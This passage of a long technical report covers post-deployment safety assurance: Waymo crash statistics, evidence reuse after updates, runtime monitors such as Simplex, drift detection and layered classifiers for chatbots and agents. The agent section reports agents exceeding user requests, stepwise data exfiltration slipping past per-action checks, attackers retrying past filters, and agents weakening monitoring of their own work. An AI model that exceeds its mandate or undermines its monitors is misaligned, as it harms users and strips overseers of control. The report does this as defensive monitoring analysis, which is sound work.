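They found no fatal crashes in those 50 million miles. Over the same distance in the same cities, a fleet of average human drivers would be expected to have 1.1 fatal involvements, and would have none about a third of the time. Waymo also accepts that it hasn't driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. It points to a simulation study in which its software avoided every reconstructed fatal crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.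 That is a reason to expect fewer deaths, but humans had caused all the simulated crashes, so the study provides little evidence about any new kind of fatal crash that the software might cause.

### Is the comparison fair?

Under-reporting is the best-known problem. Waymo must report even very light contact, while human drivers often report nothing. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the unreported 32%. Without that correction, its 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably understates its advantage on those measures.

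Teoh and colleagues avoided the correction by reading the crash reports and judging whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 22% of 736 crashes, including the doubtful ones. The method is subjective, but it errs towards making Waymo look worse, because the police were involved in only 68% of the crashes that the researchers were confident a person would report.

Location makes a large difference to the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study uses 1.27. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense areas where its cars drive most and adjusts for under-reporting, whereas the IIHS study averages over the whole urban area. Those choices probably explain most of the gap. Waymo's own crash rate in San Francisco also differs between the two sources, and is 90% below the human benchmark with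 one set of figures and 76% below with the other. Both reductions are large, but anyone setting an action threshold as a percentage of the human rate has to specify which human rate they are using.

Waymo's benchmark is also the average driver rather than a careful one. The company has compared its software in simulation with a model of a sober, attentive driver, but it doesn't know how many miles such people drive, so it cannot work out their crash rate. Professional drivers are another possible benchmark. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) used Uber and other ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, though at the time Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles there. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that public data on ride-hail drivers do not cover enough outcomes or places.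 That's fair, but a comparison with the average driver doesn't test whether Waymo meets the UK's "careful and competent" standard.

About half of the Waymo vehicles in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), which covers all US driverless operators, attributes about 42% of the gap in crash severity between driverless and human-driven vehicles to empty vehicles. Waymo answers that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The reduction in airbag deployments matches the reduction in injuries, which is a good argument that empty seats do not explain most of the benefit.

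The hardest objection to answer is that the data come from the company. Federal law requires operators to report crashes, and NHTSA can act against those that don't, but nobody has to report mileage. Waymo publishes its miles voluntarily and lets anyone download the crash data. Most other operators publish little or no mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Operators also write the crash descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless vehicle struck the other vehicle. When Jang had a language model read the descriptions, it identified the driverless vehicle as the striking one in only 7 of those crashes. Jang thinks the model picked up the operators' framing.

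Insurance claims provide a partly independent source of evidence, but the insurers' association NAMIC wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before insurers rate automated miles differently (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). Teoh and colleagues want operators to report mileage by month and location in a standard form. Their method required three people to read hundreds of crash descriptions, and their data stopped in December 2024, 19 months before they published. IIHS president David Harkey considers the present system inadequate for continuously monitoring a large-scale expansion (IIHS, 2026, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*).

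### Whether old miles count after an update

The zero-failure bound assumes that the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher, made this point about the RAND argument in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Waymo's 271 million miles, however, come from many software releases, on several generations of hardware, in a growing number of cities. After a death, the developer would also have to redesign the vehicle, and the data collected before the redesign might no longer apply, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) points out.

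Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. It argues that splitting them would leave too few crashes in each part, that recent miles carry the most weight because the fleet has grown (about 37% date from the first half of 2026), and that researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' versions of a technology such as automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the programme's overall effect on road safety, but it doesn't show whether the current release is safe. Waymo assesses that by testing each release separately before deployment.

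Counting old miles towards a new version requires a reason to believe that the new version is no worse. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how strong that belief has to be. They used conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states a few beliefs that they can defend and the calculation uses the least favourable situation consistent with them. If the assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that a vehicle's death rate is at least 100 times lower than that of human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that the vehicle's rate is no higher than that of human drivers. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, 476 million miles are needed.

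If the developer releases a new version after those 69 million miles, an assessor who is certain that it is no worse than the old one needs no further driving. An assessor who is 99% confident of this needs another 19 million clean miles, and one who is 80% confident needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed.

That last result, though it looks absurd, follows from what the assessor has assumed. The initial confidence in the design applied to the old version, and it extends to the new version only through the belief that the update made things no worse. In the least favourable case, the old version was nearly perfect and the update made it worse. A long clean record for the old version is no evidence against that case, and can even make it look more likely. The assessor could avoid the penalty by also giving independent reasons to trust the new version, for instance that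 a simple safety monitor that can stop the vehicle has not changed.

Changes in driving conditions raise the same difficulty. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticizes the usual practice of reusing all the old evidence or none of it. In its example, a vehicle moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace about 120 summer ones. The software stays the same in this example, so a software update between the seasons would need a separate argument.

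Pooling therefore depends mainly on evidence about the change, such as a review of what the developers altered and a comparison of both versions on the same recorded scenes. A developer can also run the new version in shadow mode, where it processes live sensor data but doesn't control the vehicle. Herd and colleagues build field evidence for single components this way. Shadow mode works well for a pedestrian detector but less well for driving decisions, because other road users never react to a manoeuvre the vehicle doesn't make.

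Crash counts alone can rarely show that two releases are equally safe. At Waymo's overall rate, a release would average about 0.6 serious crashes over 50 million miles. If an update had tripled the risk, there would still be a 19% chance of seeing no serious crashes over that distance.

### Counting more frequent events instead

Less serious events happen more often, so a change in their rate can be detected after fewer miles. Over the same 50 million miles, Waymo would expect about 34 crashes with a reported injury. An update that raised the risk by half would raise that to about 51, which is too many to attribute to chance. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that Waymo tracked its least severe collisions to see whether its software was improving, and that 6.1 million miles was enough to detect moderate to large differences in how often they occurred.

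A precursor is an event that happens more often than the harm of interest and tends to come before it or share its causes. To estimate deaths from precursors, an analyst needs to know the number of precursors per death. Human drivers in the IIHS data had one fatal involvement for every 184 police-reported ones. If the same ratio held for Waymo, its 64 crashes would correspond to 0.35 fatal involvements over 50 million miles, about a third of the human number.

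But there is little reason to think that driverless vehicles have the same number of deaths per crash as human drivers. Jang found that they have a different mix of crashes. The share in which one vehicle turns across another's path is less than half that of human drivers, and the share involving a single vehicle is also lower. When a driverless vehicle is in a rear-end collision, it is usually the one in front. A fleet that mostly gets hit from behind at low speed may have fewer deaths per crash than people do, or it may have more if its rare failures involve not recognizing something at full speed. In 2023 a vehicle run by Cruise, a competitor, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, which a count of minor collisions would not have predicted.

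Precursors also mislead when they can change for reasons other than safety. Developers used to publish how often safety drivers took over from the software, and the trend usually looked encouraging. Zhao and colleagues accept that extrapolating the trend can help with planning but argue against using it to support safety claims. Takeovers become rarer when the software improves, but also when safety drivers trust the software more or the company picks easier routes. A company that rewards its engineers for reducing hard braking could also end up with cars that brake too late.

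Crash counts can miss dangerous behaviour. Waymo recalled its software because vehicles had driven past stopped school buses, which can go on for months without affecting the injury rate. Such precursors are most useful to track when engineers can explain how they lead to harm and keep checking that explanation against the serious crashes that do occur.

### Why weekly checks cause false alarms

All these calculations assume that someone chooses the amount of driving in advance and examines the data once, but continuous assurance involves examining the data repeatedly. Suppose an operator's true crash rate is constant, and the operator tests every week, at the 5% significance level, whether it has changed. If each test uses only that week's data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

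Testing all the data collected so far is better, because each week's total overlaps heavily with the last. But the chance of a false alarm still rises to about 14% after five equally spaced tests, 25% after twenty and 32% after fifty, and with enough tests a false alarm is practically certain. This is because the measured rate fluctuates around the true one, and each test is another chance to measure it when it is unusually high or low.

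The error can also favour the operator. A company that keeps checking until its vehicles look significantly safer than human drivers will sometimes announce a difference that doesn't exist. In its update on Atlanta, Waymo reported reaching statistical significance as the miles accumulated. Repeated checking is unlikely to explain the 86% reduction in injury crashes there. But it could easily explain a 10% difference, and a decline in performance after a software update may well be of that size.

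The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the planned tests. With 52 weekly tests, each would use a level of about 0.1%. This limits the overall chance of a false alarm to 5%, but a real decline takes longer to detect, and the guarantee ends after the last planned test. An operator that intends to monitor a fleet indefinitely needs a test that is valid at any stopping time, meaning that the chance of it ever raising a false alarm stays below 5% however often someone checks the results and whenever they decide to stop.

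## Checking single decisions while the system runs

Crash counts and accuracy figures can show that a system has become more dangerous, but only after it has made many decisions. A runtime monitor checks one decision at a time while the system runs, and raises a signal or intervenes when the system breaks some condition. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 works on the subject and describes how engineers who lack ground truth use proxies instead, such as how far the incoming data differ from the training data.

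### The parts of a monitor

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, lists what engineers should specify for every condition they monitor. The table applies that list to three invented examples. (Lidar is a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses.)

| Part | Self-driving car | Sepsis model | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
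| Assumption watched | The driving software has seen every obstacle in its lane | The model has a recent temperature for the patient | The agent does only what the user asked for |
| Signal and update rate | Lidar scan, twice a second | Age of the last reading, every 15 minutes | Each command the agent proposes |
| Decision rule | Obstacle within 50 m and the car is not braking | Reading more than 8 hours old | A classifier scores the command as outside the request |
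| Response | Full braking | Hide the score and ask a nurse to screen the patient | Block the command |
| Deadline | Car at rest before it reaches the obstacle | Screening done within the hour | Before the command runs |
| Who confirms | Remote operator, after the stop | Nurse in charge of the ward | The user |

The assumption comes first because it determines what an alarm means and what the monitor will miss. If the hospital's monitor goes off, the sepsis score may still be right, but the hospital no longer has a reason to rely on it. The monitor would detect a thermometer feed that had stopped, but not a fresh reading in the wrong units.

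The response has to be finished by the deadline, so the alarm must come early enough to leave time for it. An alarm at the moment of collision may be accurate, but it comes too late to prevent the crash. When there is time, a person can confirm the alarm before the response, as when a user decides whether to allow a blocked command. A car has to brake first, and a person can examine the event afterwards.

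Stopping is not always safe. The survey notes that an abrupt halt could cause an injury when a robot is balancing or supporting a person. In such cases, engineers have to design another fallback, such as setting the load down slowly.

### The Simplex design

Simplex is the best-known way to build a monitor that intervenes. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test and update control software on safety-critical machines. It has a complex controller that performs well but nobody can verify, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches from one to the other. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller does not need to do everything the complex one does. In a car, for example, it may only need to brake.

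Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 6 m/s². Braking from speed *v* at a rate *a* takes *v*²/2*a*, here 33 metres. But the car keeps moving while the monitor works. It may wait up to 0.5 seconds for the next lidar scan, then need 0.1 seconds to process the scan and 0.2 seconds for the brakes to build up pressure. Over that total delay *t* of 0.8 seconds the car covers another 16 metres. The monitor must therefore take over while the obstacle is still at least

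*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* = 16 + 33 = 49 metres

away. If the engineers forgot the delay and set the switch at 33 metres, the car could hit the obstacle at about 50 km/h.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system safe from that state onwards. A common switching rule excludes a margin at the edge of the recoverable states, such as the 16 metres in the braking example. The size of the margin depends on how fast the state can change and how long one time step lasts.

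The equation also gives the car's maximum safe speed. If the lidar is certain to detect an obstacle only within 40 metres, 63 km/h is the fastest the car can go and still be guaranteed to stop in time. Scanning ten times a second instead of twice raises that speed to 71 km/h.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, tested a design of this kind in a driving simulator. They made a learned driver overlook a stationary obstacle in its lane, and it crashed in all ten runs. With a verified lidar layer that could override it, the car never crashed. But the layer also kept braking the car to a halt when the obstacle stood harmlessly in the next lane. In that scenario, the learned driver finished all ten runs on its own but only one with the layer. Letting the layer use the learned driver's estimate of the lane boundaries raised that to seven.

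The guarantee also requires that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a child who runs into the road.

### The aviation standard

The standards body ASTM has turned this design into requirements for aircraft, mainly drones. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, covers any "complex function", including machine learning, that developers have not built to the usual aviation standards. ASTM still lists the 2021 edition as active.

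F3269 adds a component that checks incoming data before the monitor uses them, for example by rejecting a compass heading outside 0 to 360 degrees. The designer sets bounds that the aircraft must never cross and a trigger threshold inside them. Crossing the threshold starts the recovery function, the standard's name for the fallback. Crossing the outer bounds means the whole arrangement has failed. Designers must account for every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery, using the same calculation as in the braking example.

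The standard also defines coverage. If *M* is the set of conditions in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour, and *R* is the set in which some recovery function works, then

coverage = *M* ∩ *R*,

and the aircraft may operate only there. A car on ice shows why both sets matter. Its lidar may detect obstacles perfectly well, but if it can brake at only 1 m/s², stopping from 72 km/h takes 200 metres, and the switch at 49 metres is worthless. The operator then has to slow the car down, give it another fallback or keep it off icy roads.

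Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that the monitor and fallback need the level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed. That is demanding, but the monitor and fallback are much simpler than that function. In return, the developer can update the complex function with little change to the certification. This makes it easier to decide how much old evidence still counts after an update, at least for the hazards that the monitor covers.

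The complex function can even be a person. F-16 fighters carry a system that lets the pilot fly until a collision with the ground is imminent. It then takes over, performs a predefined roll and pull (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021) and hands control back.

F3269 advises designers to specify an acceptable false alarm rate and to prevent rapid switching to and from the fallback, but it lets them choose the figures. An aircraft that switches to its fallback every few minutes is safe in a narrow sense, but its operator will soon want to disable the monitor.

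### Operating conditions and unfamiliar inputs

A braking monitor can measure the hazard directly, but often no simple measurement exists. Engineers use a neural network to find a runway in a photograph, for example, because they can't write a rule that does it. They can still check whether the network is working under conditions it was built for. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) combined three kinds of monitor for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing.

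Their monitor of operating conditions applies simple rules to the aircraft's position and attitude. For example, the aircraft must be within 3 nautical miles of the runway and tilted sideways by no more than 10 degrees. Engineers can verify such rules, but the rules don't detect a smear on the lens.

A monitor of unfamiliar inputs compares each input with the training data and gives it a novelty score. Suppose the training images have an average brightness of 120 with a standard deviation of 15. An image with a brightness of 165 is then three standard deviations from the average and scores 3. For several properties at once, a common score is the Mahalanobis distance *D*, given by

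*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*),

where *x* lists the properties of the new input, *μ* their averages in training and Σ how they vary together. The distance is large for an unusual combination even if each property is ordinary by itself. Another common score is the distance to the most similar training examples. Developers often compute these scores from a network's internal activations instead of the raw image.

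Dario and colleagues used a simpler method. They measured each image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, its visual complexity) and flagged the image if any value was extreme compared with the training images. Their third monitor compared the network's activations with those from past correct detections to look for signs of error.

To set the cut-off, engineers usually score a set of ordinary inputs that they kept out of training and choose the value that, for example, 99% of them stay below. With the resulting false alarm rate of 1%, a camera that takes ten images a second would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Limiting false alarms to one a day requires a rate of 1 in 864,000. By the rule of three from the mileage calculations, confirming that rate would take about 2.6 million independent images without a false alarm. Requiring five suspicious images in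 a row also reduces false alarms, but it takes half a second, during which a vehicle at 72 km/h travels 10 metres.

Engineers who have examples of the failures they want to detect can instead choose the cut-off that catches 95% of those examples, then measure how many ordinary inputs it flags. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) reports this figure because the AUC does not measure how often an alarm will sound at a given cut-off.

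The method depends on errors occurring on unfamiliar inputs, but the two are only loosely related. A network can be right about a strange image, and it can miss a pedestrian standing in good light on a street like thousands in the training data. In the second case, the novelty score is low despite the error. The network's own confidence may not help either. *TRIM* (2026) notes that object detectors make confident mistakes, and that a detector that misses an object may produce no output for it, and therefore no confidence score.

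### How well the detectors work

By a strict standard of accuracy, the runway network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. The three monitors together caught a little under half of these errors, but they also rejected correct outputs on 31.1% of all images.

Together, the monitors rejected 41% of the images and caught 48% of the errors. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 41%. The error rate fell only from 20% across all images to 18% among those the monitors let through. Most of the benefit came from the monitor of the network's activations, which did nearly twice as well as chance, while the unfamiliar-input monitor did hardly better than chance. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate the categories, so better ones may well exist, but they judge that the monitors currently reject too many images for safety-critical use.

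The unfamiliar-input monitor rejected many more images when the researchers deliberately degraded them. In the thickest fog, the network was wrong on 29% of images, and the monitor rejected nearly all images, whether the network had read them correctly or not. With a medium frosted blur, the network was wrong on 39% of images, but the monitor caught less than a sixth of the errors, presumably because this blur barely changes the four properties the monitor measures.

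Work on robots has produced similar results. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested standard novelty scores on robots that follow instructions. The scores' balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures flagged and the share of successes passed, ran from about 0.54 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. *RAPT* (2026) compared detectors for a humanoid robot while allowing false alarms in only 0.5% of episodes. Several detectors that ranked failures reasonably well lost much of their sensitivity under that limit.

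The chosen cut-off may also work less well in new situations. In *RESCUE* (2026), a monitor tuned to raise false alarms in 5% of episodes raised them in 26.5%. *RESCUE* also found that, under one test condition, every monitor raised the alarm too late for recovery in more than half of the episodes where the researchers could compare the time of the alarm with the time recovery became impossible. This was partly because the chance to recover often ended so early that an alarm at a random moment would usually have been late too.

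A monitor that keeps adjusting its cut-off can hold its false alarm rate steadier. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), the rate stayed between 8% and 9% in most simulated tests, but rose to between 19% and 37% when several kinds of drift occurred together. The monitor adjusted its cut-off only after successful episodes. When it adjusted after every episode, false alarms almost disappeared, but the share of failures it flagged fell from 94% to 29%, probably because adjusting after failures made it classify them as normal.

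These detectors seem best suited to obvious changes such as thick fog or a broken camera. Catching a high-confidence mistake in an ordinary scene calls for a second source of evidence, such as a lidar that detects a solid object where the camera software reports an empty road.

### Layered checks for chatbots and agents

Chatbots have no equivalent of lidar or a stopping distance, so providers mostly use other AI models, called classifiers, to judge whether a conversation is harmful. A careful judgement takes time and computing power, so providers check in layers, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes. Fast filters screen inputs and outputs as the conversation happens. Slower classifiers then examine the conversations that the filters flag, and providers periodically review the logs for failures that the filters cannot recognize.

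A second layer is useful because harmful conversations are rare, so even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest produces 95 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. If a slower classifier then keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, about 86 true alerts and 100 false ones remain.

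| | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the filter | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the slower classifier | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

If a person needs five minutes for each alert, the filter alone would require about 105 full-time reviewers. Adding the classifier as a second stage reduces that to two. However, reviewers would not see about 14 harmful conversations a day, because the filter misses 5 and the classifier drops the rest.

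The calculation assumes that the two stages make errors independently, both among harmful conversations and among harmless ones, which is doubtful. Many of the 10,000 false alerts will come from novelists writing about murder or nurses asking about overdoses, and whatever misled the filter may mislead the classifier too. If the classifier keeps 20% of the false alerts instead of 1%, reviewers receive about 2,000 of them a day, and only 4% of their alerts are real. Providers should therefore test the classifier on conversations that the filter has flagged.

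Repeated attempts are another problem. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each refusal probably does better. But a review of the logs can find ten blocked attempts from one account, a pattern that a filter checking one conversation at a time would miss.

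Random sampling is a poor way to find what the other layers missed. A daily sample of 10,000 conversations would include one of the 14 missed ones about once every 70 days. Reviewers do better when they search for known patterns, follow up on complaints and plant test conversations to check that the filter catches 95%.

Timing matters more for agents than for chatbots. A slow classifier can still suspend a chatbot user after a harmful answer has gone out, but it cannot restore a database that an agent has deleted. Anthropic therefore checks each of its agent's actions before it executes. A fast filter gives a one-word verdict, and the classifier reasons at length only about the actions that the filter flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might affect its decision.

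BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* reports that in Anthropic's tests, the check raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 real requests. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial data leaks and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than the user wanted. Because there were only 52 of these real cases, the true miss rate for them could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

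The usual alternative to a classifier is to ask the user to approve each action. Anthropic compared the two on the same 1,053 dangerous commands. According to a summary on Hyrax, a website for developers, people blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%. People's rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the classifier's rate stayed flat. The company was testing its own product, but the human decline fits what happened with sepsis alerts. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant approval requests, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

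Checking actions one at a time can also miss a harmful sequence. An agent may read a customer file, compress it and upload it to an outside server, and each step may look normal by itself. Mirto and colleagues argue for judging the whole sequence, which requires the monitor to record what the agent has already done.

### When the monitor fails

Some failures go undetected by automated monitors because the monitors weren't set up to check for them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A provider that closes its complaints channel because it has good monitors could lose more than a third of its warnings.

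Stale data are harder to notice because a frozen sensor can keep sending its last normal value. The monitor should therefore check each reading's age as well as its content, and treat an old reading as missing.

When a monitor raises too many alerts, people start to ignore it, even if it works. People also missed alerts during the July 2026 intrusion involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. An operator can limit the load by giving each alert an owner and a deadline, and by counting the alerts that nobody answered in time.

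A second check adds less protection when it shares blind spots with the first. If a detector and its monitor each miss 1% of obstacles independently, both miss the same obstacle in 1 case in 10,000. But if low sun blinds both in 0.5% of cases, they fail together at least 50 times as often. Bansal and colleagues proved that a safety layer may not use data from any component that also feeds the detector it supervises, because one fault could then corrupt both. They let it use the lane estimates, which do not feed the obstacle detector. But lane estimation and obstacle detection can still depend on the same sensors, and the guarantee does not cover a bad sensor reading that misleads both. The same concern applies when a provider uses one language model both to run an agent and to judge its actions.

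AI agents have sometimes weakened the monitoring of their own work, so a monitor should run where the agent has no permission to change it.

The monitor can also stop working. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the monitor and the simple controller both run correctly in every control cycle. The usual safeguard is for the monitor to send a regular "still working" signal. If the signal stops, the switch moves to the fallback without waiting for an alarm. F3269 also requires designers to detect and handle failures of the monitor, the switch and the fallback. For robots, the 2026 survey adds that the protection on the machine has to keep working when central monitoring or the network goes down.

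The right fallback depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. A car that loses its monitor should slow down and stop somewhere safe, and a hospital can return to screening by nurses. If the chatbot's filter fails for an hour, about 417,000 conversations go unchecked, about 4 of them harmful. The provider could reasonably keep answering everyday questions, refuse the most dangerous topics and run the filter over the logs afterwards. An agent with access to a production database should pause until its monitor is working again.

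## Detecting a fall in quality across many decisions

A runtime monitor can stop a car in front of an obstacle, but it cannot show that a model's error rate has risen from 2% to 4%. Detecting that rise requires comparing many decisions with the correct answers, which often arrive late, cover only some of the decisions or never arrive.

### Late, partial and missing ground truth

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the time between making a decision and learning its outcome the blind period. A bank learns that a card payment was fraudulent days or weeks later, when the customer complains. Insurance claims and many medical outcomes take months or years. Regulated firms also add manual checks to every software change, so six months or more can pass between the first sign of a problem and its confirmation.

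Ground truth also tends to cover an unrepresentative set of cases. Suppose a bank's model flags 1,000 payments out of a million, and investigators find that 300 of them are fraudulent. The bank now knows that 30% of the flags were right, but not how much fraud was in the 999,000 payments the model let through. If investigators check 1,000 of those at random and find two frauds, the model has probably missed about 2,000. With only two frauds found, the true number could be anywhere from about 240 to 7,200.

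Sometimes the decision itself prevents anyone from learning whether it was right. A bank that refuses a loan doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome used to judge it. Suppose a sepsis model flags 200 patients, 50 of whom would develop sepsis if nobody intervened. Nurses treat them early and prevent 20 of the cases. The records then show 30 correct alerts out of 200 (15%) instead of 50 (25%). The model will appear to get worse as the ward prevents more cases. Acting on alerts can also make a model look better than it is. When the labels come from orders for cultures and antibiotics, as in the 2026 validation of Epic's model, an alert that prompts a doctor to order them helps produce the label that confirms it.

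The cleanest remedy is to leave a small random share of decisions unaffected by the model. A bank can approve a few hundred applicants it would normally refuse and treat the losses as the cost of measurement. A hospital can't ethically withhold warnings it believes are correct, so it has to rely on weaker comparisons, such as outcomes before and after it switched the model on. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, lists drift and feedback loops between people and AI among the unsolved problems of monitoring.

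### Changes in inputs and changes in the right answer

Data drift is a change in the inputs, and concept drift is a change in how the inputs relate to the correct answers. Label drift, a change in how common each answer is, rarely occurs by itself, according to Naveed and colleagues. The distinction between data drift and concept drift matters because people can observe data drift without knowing the correct answers.

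Data drift can do harm even if the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. At its lower setting, the hospital's model catches 98% of sepsis cases among patients under 75 and 86% among older ones. Suppose the share of older patients doubles from 20% to 40%, and sepsis remains equally common in both groups. The model works as well as before in each group, but it now misses 34 cases per 10,000 patients instead of 22. If false alarms stay the same, this exceeds the 31 missed cases at which the hospital had decided to return to screening by nurses.

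Other data drift is harmless. If the hospital buys thermometers that show two decimal places instead of one, a sensitive statistical test will detect a change in the temperature data, even though hardly any scores will change.

Concept drift can do harm even when the inputs stay the same. Suppose 1 in 1,000 small payments from a customer's usual phone is fraudulent, so a model approves them all. Thieves then learn to take over the phones, and the rate rises to 5 in 1,000. The amounts, shops and devices look the same as before, so a chart of the inputs shows no change even though losses have grown fivefold.

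Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 card transactions, adding artificial drift and simulating label delays of 30 to 180 days. A combination of indirect indicators detected the drift every time the inputs changed, but never when only the relation between inputs and labels changed. No test on the inputs alone could have detected the second kind of drift, because the distribution of the inputs stayed the same.

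### Comparing input distributions

A common measure of data drift in finance is the population stability index. An analyst divides a feature such as age into bands and compares the share *p* of recent cases in each band with the share *q* in a reference period:

PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) ln(*p*/*q*).

The index is zero if nothing has changed. By convention, a value above 0.2 is a significant shift, but Solozobov points out that this figure has no theoretical basis and no known error rate. For the hospital's two age groups, the index is

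0.2 × ln(0.4/0.2) − 0.2 × ln(0.6/0.8) = 0.196.

The shift that made the model worse than the nurses would therefore narrowly fail to raise an alarm. A better cut-off for each feature would reflect how much the model's performance depends on that feature.

The choice of reference data also affects what a detector can find. If the detector keeps adding recent cases to its reference set, the set fills up with changed data after a shift, and the evidence of the shift weakens. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, keep the set fixed instead. The comparisons are not independent, because they all reuse the same data, but they derive a correction for this. They also prove that the size of the reference set sets an upper limit on the power of every method that makes no assumption about how the data are distributed. A hospital that kept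 only a few dozen records from its original validation may therefore be unable to detect a modest shift, however many new patients it observes.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Many models give a probability with each answer. A model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often its answers are correct, so that 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are correct. A calibrated model's average confidence is therefore an estimate of its accuracy that requires no labelling.

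Suppose a model gives 600 answers with 95% confidence and 400 with 70%. Its estimated accuracy is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%. If harder cases start to arrive, and only 300 of the next 1,000 answers have 95% confidence while the rest have 70%, the estimate falls to 77.5%. So the method can distinguish harmful data drift from harmless drift, which the stability index cannot do.

Estimating accuracy from a model's confidence fails when that confidence is no longer well calibrated. Suppose 60% of a model's answers have 95% confidence and the rest average 70%, giving an estimated accuracy of 85%. If the answers with 95% confidence are now right only 80% of the time, true accuracy falls to 76%, but the estimate stays at 85% because the model is as confident as before. Solozobov makes this objection to the best-known open-source version of the method, NannyML's, which tends to overestimate performance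 after concept drift. An operator can use the estimate as an early warning between rounds of labelling, but a reassuring estimate is poor evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

### Labelling a random sample

The dependable alternative is to pick cases at random and pay people to find the correct answers. The sample has to include cases the model didn't flag, or it will have the same flaw as the bank's check.

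Many organizations can label a sample of 100 cases a day, but this gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. At a true error rate of 2%, a week's 700 labels would contain about 14 errors, and the 95% interval would run from about 1% to 3%. The estimate is rougher for small groups. If a fifth of the patients are over 75, a random sample includes only about 140 of them a week. The hospital can label more cases from older patients, as long as it weights each group by its true share of patients when calculating the overall rate.

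A second model can make an estimate based on human labels more precise. Suppose a language model checks 1,500 cases and finds errors in 3% of them. People and the language model then both check another 100 cases, in which people find 4 errors and the language model finds 3. The corrected estimate is 3% + (4% − 3%) = 4%. The human labels remove the language model's bias on average, and the large number of machine-labelled cases reduces the noise if the language model usually agrees with people. If it doesn't, the estimate can be noisier than one from the human labels alone.

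### The cumulative-sum rule

Once labels arrive regularly, someone has to decide when a run of errors is more than bad luck. Testing each week's figures separately ignores evidence from earlier weeks, and repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, instead keeps a running score. It requires two error rates, the normal one and the one the operator wants to detect.

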